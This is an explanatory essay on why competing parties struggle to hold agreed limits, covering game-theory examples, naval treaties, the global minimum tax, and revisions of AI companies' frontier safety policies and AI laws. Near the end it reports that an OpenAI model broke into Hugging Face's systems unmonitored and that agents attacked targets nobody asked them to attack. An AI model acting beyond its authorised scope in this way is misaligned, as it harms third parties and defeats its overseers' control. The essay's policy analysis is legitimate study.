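Stricter limits are harder to hold because a firm that breaks one takes more customers from its rival. If both firms have a weight of 0.3, they can't hold the one-week limit that is best for them. The strictest limit they can hold is a cut of about 1.4 weeks. Each firm loses only about $80,000 per release compared with the one-week limit, so they should accept the looser limit rather than sign an agreement that will fail.

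With a weight of 0.45, the firms could hold even the full 12-week test, although both would make more with 11 weeks. The strictest limit that firms can hold may therefore be laxer or stricter than the best one.

At that weight they could also hold any other limit up to the six weeks they would cut in a race. A four-week cut would hold very well, even though each firm would lose 4 million on every release. The threat of a race can keep firms at a limit they have already accepted, but it doesn't determine which limit they accept. Round numbers and existing practice help them agree on one.

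### What makes a limit easier or harder to hold

A weight of one third should be easy to reach if the rival notices a breach before the next release, since few managers would value next year's dollar at only 33 cents. If the rival takes two releases to notice, the firm collects the 6.75 million twice, and the weight needed for a one-week limit rises from 0.33 to 0.58. If the rival takes three, the weight needed is 0.69.

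The weight also has to include the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose a firm values next year's money at 90% of this year's but sees only a one-in-three chance that the contest will continue. Its weight is then 0.3, and the one-week limit fails. A race for a final prize, such as a patent or a lead that nobody can close, lowers the weight in this way. If both firms know which release will be the last, the agreement may never start. Neither will hold back on the last release, so neither has anything to lose by breaking the agreement on the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier release.

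Adding rivals can make a limit easier to hold at first, then harder. In the earlier version of the example in which each firm's harm spreads evenly across the industry, three firms can hold a one-week limit with a weight of only 0.25, and four with 0.2, because the race they would fall back into is much worse with more firms. Beyond four firms, the race can't get any worse because nobody has any tests left to cut, and the weight needed starts to rise again.

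In practice, a larger group has more ways to fail. If each firm has a 90% chance of being patient enough to keep its word, two firms will both be patient 81% of the time, but six will all be patient only 53% of the time. There are also more firms to watch and more chances that one of them will mistake an innocent delay for a breach.

Mistakes are a good reason to answer a breach with a temporary race rather than a permanent one. If the firms race for one release and then return to the limit, the firm that breaches it still gains 6.25 million and then loses 12.5 million on the next release. That deters any firm with a weight of at least 0.5, and a misunderstanding leads to only one bad release.

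Penalties can also keep firms within the limit without a race. A firm certain to be fined more than 6.25 million for breaking the limit would stay within it even if it cared only about the current release. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the fine has to be more than 12.5 million.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A firm can promise to cut only one week whatever its rival does. The promise is easy to understand and doesn't require inspectors to watch the rival. But it gives the rival no reason to hold back, and the firm loses customers on every release, so people will doubt that it can keep the promise for long.

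A conditional commitment, such as "We will cut only one week for as long as you do", gives the rival a reason to hold back if the rival believes the threat to cut further. The threat is believable in this example because each firm would cut six weeks anyway if it had no agreement to protect.

A binding commitment takes the decision away from the firm. The firm might sign a contract with a large penalty, or a government might require all firms to run the 11-week test. The firms no longer have to be patient, but somebody has to enforce the commitment, and it is harder to change when it turns out to be wrong.

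The wording of a conditional commitment matters because some wordings let one firm's lapse lower the standard for everyone and do nothing to raise it again. Suppose five firms, all testing for 11 weeks, each promise to test for at least as long as their least careful rival. One falls behind schedule and tests for eight, so the other four are free to do the same, and they do. The next year, the first firm returns to 11 weeks. Each of the other four still has rivals testing for eight, so the promise doesn't require it to follow, and the first firm soon sees little reason to stay at 11.

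Matching can be harmless. With only two firms and instant matching, neither can get ahead by cutting, so each does best at the shared optimum of one week. Matching does harm when the least careful firm has different interests or has made a mistake, because its choice then sets the standard for firms that would never have chosen it. Competitor clauses in some AI companies' safety policies raise the same concern.

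Now suppose each firm instead promises to test for at least 10 weeks, and for 11 if all the others do. If everyone goes to 11 and one firm then slips to eight, the others go back to 10 but no lower, and they return to 11 when that firm recovers. The weakness is that every firm may wait for another to move first. They can avoid this by agreeing on a date to change together.

### When everyone knows where the danger is

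The two firms need threats to hold their limit because each further cut differs from the last only in degree. If there is a danger point and everyone knows where it is, firms may stay within the limit because they fear the danger, even if no rival threatens them.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with students in groups of ten, in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) and *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). Each student had 11 euros and could buy up to 20 chips for the group. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost 1 euro each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few, every member lost 15 euros. Each student also had a separate fund of 20 euros, which they couldn't spend on chips, so that nobody would lose their own money.

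When the group needed exactly 150 chips, the fair solution was for everyone to buy 15. Each student then finished with 12.50 euros, apart from the separate fund. If nobody bought any, each finished 4 euros down. In other versions, the students knew only a range, and a computerized wheel picked the threshold after they had bought their chips. Ten groups played each version:

| Number of chips needed | Average bought by a group | Result |
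|---|---|---|
| 150 | 151 | Eight groups avoided the loss |
| 145 to 155 | 154 | Four groups were certain to avoid it, and six had a 30% to 80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | 117 | No group avoided it |
| 135 to 165 | 113 | No group avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | 77 | Nine groups were certain to lose, and one had a 7% chance of avoiding it |

Theory had predicted a sudden change between the second and third rows. Buying another expensive chip costs a student 95 cents, because she pays 1 euro and gets 5 cents back. If the range is 10 chips wide and the group has reached it, her chip lowers the chance of losing 15 euros by 10 percentage points, which is worth 1.50 euros to her. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only 75 cents. The two amounts are equal when the range is 15/0.95, or about 15.8, chips wide. With a wider range, each student would rather leave the last few chips to someone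 else, although the group would still gain by buying enough to be safe.

The students could announce in advance how many chips they meant to buy. When the threshold was known, 98% bought at least as many as they had pledged. When it had the widest range of possible values, only 18% did, although the average pledge was slightly higher. So pledges reliably predicted behaviour only when keeping them was in the students' interest.

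These results suggest that research into where a danger begins can help rivals hold a limit, but only if it narrows the range enough. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 raised the average purchase by about half, but every group still lost. The 2012 experiment also found that uncertainty about the size of the loss didn't have this effect, so locating the danger may help more than describing it in greater detail.

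The students played for real money only once, so nobody could punish a broken pledge in a later round. Firms or countries that meet repeatedly might do better under the same uncertainty. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people also cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

### Limits on battleships

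Between the world wars, navies had no known danger point and no court to enforce their agreements. A 36,000-ton battleship is much like a 35,000-ton one, but each navy wanted ships at least as large as its rivals'.

At a conference in Washington in 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap 15 old American ships and 15 still under construction, 846,000 tons in all, if Britain scrapped ships too (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) then limited the total tonnage of replacement battleships to 525,000 each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, a ratio of about 5:5:3:1.7:1.7. It also banned new battleships that exceeded 35,000 tons or carried guns larger than 16 inches.

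The treaty also provided for revision. Its closing articles (copy at ibiblio, an online library) let any country call a conference if changed circumstances affected its security. Another conference was to meet after eight years to consider new technology, and any country that wanted to leave had to give two years' notice.

Competition soon moved to smaller ships. The treaty held cruisers to 10,000 tons but didn't limit how many a country could build, so navies built cruisers up to that size. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan also limited their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy stayed out of that part, so the three countries added an "escalator clause". The clause, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, let a country raise its own total if it thought an outsider's new ships threatened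 its security, and the other two could then raise theirs in proportion.

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and walked out of the next conference just over a year later. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty without Japan in 1936. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* shows that they kept the 35,000-ton limit and agreed to lower the gun limit from 16 inches to 14, but only if every country in the Washington treaty accepted this by April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit went back to 16 inches. The failed attempt to tighten the limit put Britain at a disadvantage, because it had already begun battleships designed for 14-inch guns, while the Americans were able to switch theirs to 16.

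Germany and Italy also cheated on weight, building battleships of over 40,000 tons and declaring them as 35,000. Japan, no longer bound by any limit, began building the *Yamato* behind screens in November 1937. It would weigh more than 60,000 tons and carry 18-inch guns.

In February 1938, according to a chronology at ibiblio, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for its building plans, citing persistent reports of oversized ships. Japan refused. The 1936 treaty allowed its members to exceed the limits if an outsider built or authorized a ship above them. Japan had been building the *Yamato* for four months by March, when Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, said that the United States wanted to use this clause but had no "completely convincing evidence" that any outsider had built or authorized such a ship. He relied instead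 on Japan's refusal to provide information.

Secretary of State Cordell Hull didn't want any new upper limit, but the three countries agreed on one of 45,000 tons that June. The First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that this was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure everyone would accept (Hansard, 1938). He added that Britain would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the present and hoped other European navies would do the same. France had already said it would stay at 35,000 tons unless another European power went further, according to *Navy Strength*, a press report from that April in Papers Past. In the same report, Japanese naval circles warned that American escalation would force Japan to build bigger ships, though Japan was already building them.

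The escalator clause made the members consult for three months, and they kept a ceiling, though a much higher one, rather than going straight to unlimited ships. War ended the arrangement in 1939 before anyone could see whether that ceiling would hold. *Factors Affecting Arms Control, 1919-39* warns against drawing general lessons from such unusual cases, and Japan's change of policy had causes far beyond the wording of a treaty. But the 1938 increase shows how slow detection weakens a limit. The members had to decide how to respond to ships they couldn't see, and their only response was to allow themselves bigger ships too.

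### The 15% minimum tax

To limit tax competition, more than 130 countries agreed in October 2021 that multinational groups with annual revenue of at least 750 million euros should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country where they operate.

Negotiators reached 15% by bargaining rather than by calculating the best rate. It was a round number that low-tax countries could just about accept. The Biden administration first proposed 21%, then came down to "at least 15%", and the G7 group of rich countries adopted that wording in June 2021. Ireland, whose 12.5% rate had attracted many American companies, objected to "at least" because it left room for a higher rate later. Ireland signed in October after negotiators removed the phrase.

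The agreement responds to a low tax rate by taking away its benefit, so other countries don't have to cut their own rates or threaten to. Suppose a French group earns 100 million euros in a country that taxes the profit at 5%. That country can collect the missing 10 million itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, France can collect the money. If the group's home country has no such rule, other countries where the group operates may collect it. The low-tax country can't save the group any money by refusing to take part, so it may as well keep the revenue. By contrast, a breach of the naval limits led other countries to build bigger ships.

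The real minimum is often below 15%, though. A group can exempt profit equal to 5% of its payroll and physical assets in a country, and a larger share during the first ten years. If the French group has 400 million euros of payroll and assets in the low-tax country, 20 million of its profit is exempt from the top-up, so it pays 13 million in tax rather than 15 million. The rules also exempt international shipping and very small operations, and they treat some tax credits as ordinary income. Governments can therefore still compete by attracting factories and staff, or by paying subsidies.

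The United States never adopted the agreement. In 2025, Congress considered an extra tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies, but dropped it after the other G7 countries agreed to look for a compromise. In January 2026, the wider group of almost 150 countries accepted a compromise under which other countries will no longer collect top-up taxes on the foreign profits of US-based groups, because the United States has minimum taxes of its own. These groups still pay any domestic top-up tax in the countries where they earn the profit.

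This matters because the American tax on foreign profits works differently, combining a group's profits across foreign countries. A group can therefore partly offset profit taxed at 5% in one country against profit taxed at 25% in another. A low-tax country that abolished its domestic top-up tax could now offer American groups a saving that other governments wouldn't cancel. That brings back some of the temptation the agreement was meant to remove. Groups based elsewhere can also fairly complain that they face stricter rules.

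The 15% minimum still applies in most of the European Union, Britain, Japan and many other countries, and the 2026 arrangement includes a review by 2029. So far the rate has stayed the same but its coverage has shrunk, which someone tracking only the rate would miss.

### When to move a limit

Both cases show how revising a rule can become a way to escape it, even when the reasons for revising it are legitimate. The two firms can guard against this by deciding in advance what would lead them to change their 11-week limit.

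The firms might agree to drop the last week of testing if it stops finding serious faults, and to add a week if too many faults appear after release. They should also say how much evidence they need. If the last week catches a serious fault in one product out of ten, there is a 35% chance that it will find none in the next ten products. The chance that it finds none in 30 is about 4%, so 30 clean results are a much better reason to drop the week. Writing the condition down first also stops the firms from choosing a convenient number of products after they have seen the results.

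The evidence should be about harm. A rival's shorter test makes the manager's own test more expensive to keep, but it isn't evidence that a shorter test is safe unless the rival has sold enough products for faults to show up. Similarly, a clause in the 1936 naval treaty barred a country from citing another member's shipbuilding as a change of circumstances if that shipbuilding stayed within the treaty's limits.

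A firm that is losing customers may still need some relief, and it can take a small amount for a fixed period. If the rival cuts six weeks and the firm moves from a one-week cut to a two-week cut, it recovers 2.25 million of the 6.25 million it loses by holding back. The agreement could allow this for two releases, after which the 11-week test returns automatically. With this end date, the people who want to keep the shorter test have to make the case for it, instead of those who want the longer test back.

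Someone outside the two firms should decide whether the conditions have been met, because each firm has a reason to see its rival's breaches and overlook its own. Under the naval treaties, each country judged for itself whether its security required bigger ships. An outside judge would have needed access to the shipyards to do better. A judge who saw only Hull's evidence in March 1938 would have had to reject his case. The agreement should therefore give the judge a right to inspect, and it should specify what happens if a firm refuses. Treating a refusal as a breach is harsh on a firm with honest secrets to protect, but without that rule the easiest way to cheat would be to withhold information.

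Finally, the procedure must allow for tightening the limit as well as relaxing it. The 1936 treaty scheduled talks for 1940 on smaller ships and guns, but by then its members were building larger ones or were at war. If the manager's firm moves to a 10-week test, it could keep the eleventh week's laboratory open for the first year so that the board can reverse its decision if the fault reports get worse.

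## Limits set by AI companies and AI laws

AI developers face the same problem as the two firms, but their products change every few months. Several have published a *frontier safety policy*, in which a company promises certain safeguards once its models reach certain levels of ability. The companies set these limits themselves and can change them, so successive versions show whether and how the limits change as competitors push further.

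### Turning a scale into steps

A model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon increases gradually. A policy divides this gradual increase into steps by setting a level of ability (a capability threshold), the safeguards a model needs once it reaches that level, and a duty to stop if those safeguards aren't ready.

One threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. A model that reached this threshold needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which meant defences against persistent attempts at misuse and enough security to keep criminals from stealing the model. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was well below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having reached it. If the protections weren't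 ready and no temporary measure was equally effective, Anthropic had to withdraw the model. It also had to pause training on any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argued in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that AI companies should promise to take specific steps if a model turns out to have a particular ability. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on these promises, and a company doesn't have to slow down for a danger that never appears. Karnofsky expected early commitments to contain mistakes but thought companies should make them anyway and revise them as they learned. Tests and safeguards take a long time to develop, so a company that waited for a settled science of AI risk might have none ready when it needed them.

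If he is right, revising a commitment is not in itself a failure, but outsiders then have to work out whether a company is correcting a mistake or giving in to pressure.

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test a model every three months and whenever the model's *effective compute* grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training the model would have taken without any improvement in methods. Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that its tests would give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute where it expected real danger. A model that just missed triggering one test could then grow fourfold before the next, and would still have to grow by another half to become dangerous.

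Anthropic soon changed the numbers. In an October 2024 review, included in its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted finishing one round of tests three days late. It then lengthened the interval to six months, because rushing made the tests worse. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, because nobody could yet predict a model's abilities precisely enough to say how large a buffer was.

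In explaining its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) also called the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had begun passing most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models tend to be available by the time such a trial ends. Rizzo and Whitman call this problem empirical vagueness.

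### The pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. To avoid a race to the bottom, it would judge each model's danger as if other companies' language models didn't exist, so it couldn't use rivals as an excuse. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and even then Anthropic would loosen its limits only in consultation with governments.

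Under Anthropic's policy as of May 2025, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic itself would then add little to the risk. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, dropped the general pledge. The company now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers:

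- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with two rivals and one of them is careless, which is when competitive pressure is strongest.

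The new policy resembles the better of the two conditional promises discussed earlier, in which each firm tests for at least 10 weeks, and for 11 if all the others do. Anthropic has a minimum that it intends to keep whatever others do, including its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, and a higher standard that applies if everyone else meets it. But the higher standard no longer applies if even one rival fails to meet it, and much of the minimum consists of public goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

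Anthropic later softened the change slightly. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause in other situations. In July it wrote in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it "would strongly consider" doing so, a commitment it could keep without ever pausing.

### What other developers promise about rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could create new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it.

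OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause as soon as OpenAI published it.

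Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties protections to what the company calls critical capability levels. In the February 2025 version, the company warned that whether it adopted these protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some protections do much less good when only one developer uses them. For example, guarding a model against theft achieves little if thieves can steal an equally capable one from another developer.

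| Policy | If safeguards aren't ready | If a rival lacks safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause scaling or delay release | No change, except in an extreme emergency |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Hold back release at High, and protect development too at Critical | May adjust requirements, on four conditions |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Withdraw the model and pause training if temporary measures fail | May lower required safeguards |
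| Anthropic, February 2026 | Delay if clearly ahead, or if all rivals are safe | No duty to delay unless clearly ahead |

Competitor clauses assume that one developer adds little risk once another has behaved badly. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 10% chance of catastrophe, and four other developers would each add two percentage points by dropping their own safeguards. Each can call its two points small, but together they raise the chance to 18%. Glover's bandits made the same mistake when they judged the theft of each bean separately. OpenAI's condition about overall risk prevents this mistake only if the company accounts for how other developers will respond to its adjustment.

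### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' replies

Anthropic gave three reasons for the 2026 rewrite: the thresholds were ambiguous, which weakened the public case for action; governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth; and one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. For the third reason, Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

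Anthropic openly cited competition as a reason for the decision. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

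In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them conclude that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, which since 2023 has required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. But critics have a fair complaint about the change itself, because competition was not a surprise in 2026. Anthropic had considered it in 2023 and explicitly refused to treat rivals' dangerous models as an excuse, so people were right to read the pledge as unconditional.

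The claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe is harder to settle. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone makes catastrophe less likely, but the model assumes that all labs are equally careful. Anthropic's argument holds only if Anthropic is considerably more careful than the labs that would take its place. That could be true, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing it. The company also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it weakened the pledge because of a forecast. A defender can reply that announcing the change early was more honest than waiting until a pause was required.

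### When companies held back anyway

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Soon afterwards, OpenAI announced it couldn't rule out that another model, Astra, had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

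OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that the company began requiring a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which increases computing by roughly 20%.

A prior limit probably caused this in part. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons, and the existing framework required safeguards during development at that level. But the break-in also showed that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped, a gap it had to close.

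Some critics think the limit should have applied sooner. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading the model that attacked Hugging Face had already reached the Critical level. It had worked independently over a weekend, trying different lines of attack and combining several previously unknown flaws. If he is right, OpenAI passed its limit without noticing, and an incident, rather than the threshold, prompted it to act. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was by then rewriting the framework, so it was revising the limit while applying it.

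In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organizations instead of releasing it to the public, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. No written threshold required this. In 2025, Anthropic had listed cyber operations as an ability to watch and mentioned restricted access as one possible response, but it set no level at which restrictions would begin. Its 2026 table of thresholds doesn't include cyberattacks. Limiting access costs a company less than withholding a model from everyone, since the selected customers can pay for it. Concern about harm is still the most natural explanation for the decision, because Anthropic passed up sales to everyone else.

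### Compute thresholds in law

A law can't easily refer to "dangerous" models without saying how to recognise them. European and Californian lawmakers used the number of arithmetic operations performed in training a model as the criterion.

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as systemic risks or change the threshold.

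California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

Models do not change in kind at either number. When negotiators agreed on the European law in late 2023, the Commission explained that 10^25 would capture the most advanced models of the time, which it took to be GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The figure of 10^26 came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, and it was above any model then known. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but California's lawmakers kept the number. Both figures are powers of ten, and the second was already familiar from earlier use, so they have the usual features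 of a focal point. Holmes would have asked only whether they were far from any reasonable figure.

As algorithms improve, developers can train increasingly capable models without crossing a fixed computing threshold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, developers can match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 10^25 about 27 months later. The estimate is uncertain, and the delay could be from about 17 months to almost four years.

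Growing budgets have the opposite effect, because as more developers can afford 10^25 operations, the European threshold covers models that are no longer near the frontier. A lawmaker who wants to regulate only the leading models should therefore raise the threshold over time, but one concerned about a fixed level of ability should lower it.

Effective compute would solve part of this problem, since it counts improvements in methods as well as raw computing. But Anthropic estimated it from its models' performance on a set of test data, and a regulator would find that estimate harder to check than a count of operations. A limit on training also misses improvements that developers can make without much more training, by giving a model more computing when it answers questions.

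The two laws also leave the most important choices to the companies. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it has published, but it writes the framework itself and can loosen it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law requires all large developers to disclose their frameworks but doesn't set a level of safety they must all meet. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate document, so it can commit to more than the law requires in its main policy and later drop those extra commitments.

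### One weakened commitment and one kept

The end of the pause pledge fares badly under the rules for revision set out for the two firms. In 2023 Anthropic had described an emergency that would justify loosening its limits, and that emergency hadn't happened. Two of its three reasons for ending the pledge, politics and the difficulty of acting alone, concern the burden of the pledge rather than the danger of its models. The third, ambiguous thresholds, means the company knew less about the danger than it had hoped, which isn't evidence that the danger was small. Anthropic set no date or condition for restoring the pledge. It had to consult the external trust, but the trust couldn't block the change.

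Anthropic did publish its reasons and has since strengthened outside scrutiny. Version 3.2 let the trust request external reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

The ASL-3 protections are the best example of a commitment that Anthropic kept. Anthropic put them in place for relevant models in May 2025, without an accident forcing it to act. It wasn't certain that any model had passed the weapons threshold, but its policy required the protections in case of doubt. In 2026 it promised to maintain or improve them.

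But that same month Anthropic also narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. The company explained that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. That reason is based on harm, as it should be, but the timing invites suspicion because Anthropic itself decided to relax the standard in the month it had to meet it.

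Anthropic kept its commitment to these protections, whose cost it has described as reasonable, and dropped another commitment that might have been ruinous. This behavior is consistent with a company that holds only to convenient limits, but also with one that had learned which safeguards are feasible.

In 2025, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, hadn't reached that level but admitted that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the threshold with the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. By July, the threshold would be met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost,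 or if the pace of progress doubled for reasons that plausibly included automation.

Version 3.0 also contains a less demanding threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, which covers some of the same danger. Anthropic had also been publishing reports on that danger without waiting for a model to cross the old threshold. Without this context, the change looks like Anthropic loosening a limit as the models approach it.

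Since 2023, Anthropic's duties to stop have mostly become looser, although it added some thresholds, and its duties to report have mostly become stricter. The policy has therefore drifted in the part that would be hardest to keep. The record can't show what caused this, because competition, better knowledge and a change in American politics all arrived together, and no similar company developed frontier models without rivals. It also can't show whether Anthropic would have paused under the old pledge. If a common rule ever removes the pressure from competitors, the company's next revision will help show whether that pressure was the cause, because any limit it gave up only for that reason should then come back.

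## The proposed waiting period for self-improving AI

AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this could lead to *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says that no system can do this yet and that it isn't inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

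Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says self-improvement is a matter of degree and complains that people often treat it as something a company either does or doesn't do. It ranges from a model writing code for filtering data to each model building the next without any human understanding how. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes him asking for "a principled way to draw a line somewhere between these extremes". He proposes a waiting period as a way to draw that line.

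### Why Amodei wants to slow down

In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

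He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models were then too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. Researchers can learn from today's models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes they could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities, and they spent that time on making AI pursue the goals people intend.

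Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with an employee's access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that those countries' governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call to pace progress and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", but neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

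Agreeing to slow down is easier than agreeing on how to do it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as choosing how fast AI development proceeds, but says that "no one knows what that means" in practice. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, wants humans to keep control of AI, and his plan requires capping the rate of progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Barak doesn't know a good way to set the cap.

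### How the wait would work

Amodei published the second part of his essay on 30 November. Under the law he proposes, a company that has trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities couldn't use it to improve later frontier models for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. The company could still use the new model for safety work and continue capability research with older models.

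Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would keep the loop of AI building AI from running out of control and give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one.

Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. Amodei calls it an experiment and a "first small step", and according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he admits it is much shorter than the wait he wants lawmakers to require. The Straits Times reports that he argues even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

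That case is stronger for having some wait than for making it 14 days. Introducing a short wait gives people a chance to step in between one model and the next, while extending it from 14 days to 60 only gives them more time. But if the model joins the research on day 15 whatever the tests found, the wait only slows the loop down. Amodei's proposed law addresses this by letting the agency lengthen the wait and letting regulators block a model's internal use if the risk is unacceptable.

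### The six-week delay

Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. According to Diario TI, Anthropic also built tightly restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal.

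Amodei says that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead, so it is probably a larger sacrifice than the 14-day wait. But the delay happens only once, whereas the wait applies to every new frontier model.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already told investors about the delay. Its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, said the company had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect it against theft. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus supports Amodei's account of the reason, but it also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay before presenting it as an example for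 others.

### How much time a wait buys

Häggström, a critic who wants AI companies to stop, estimates that waiting 14 days per generation of models would add up to 84 days. This assumes that there are six more generations before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that nothing else happens during each wait. He calls these assumptions optimistic.

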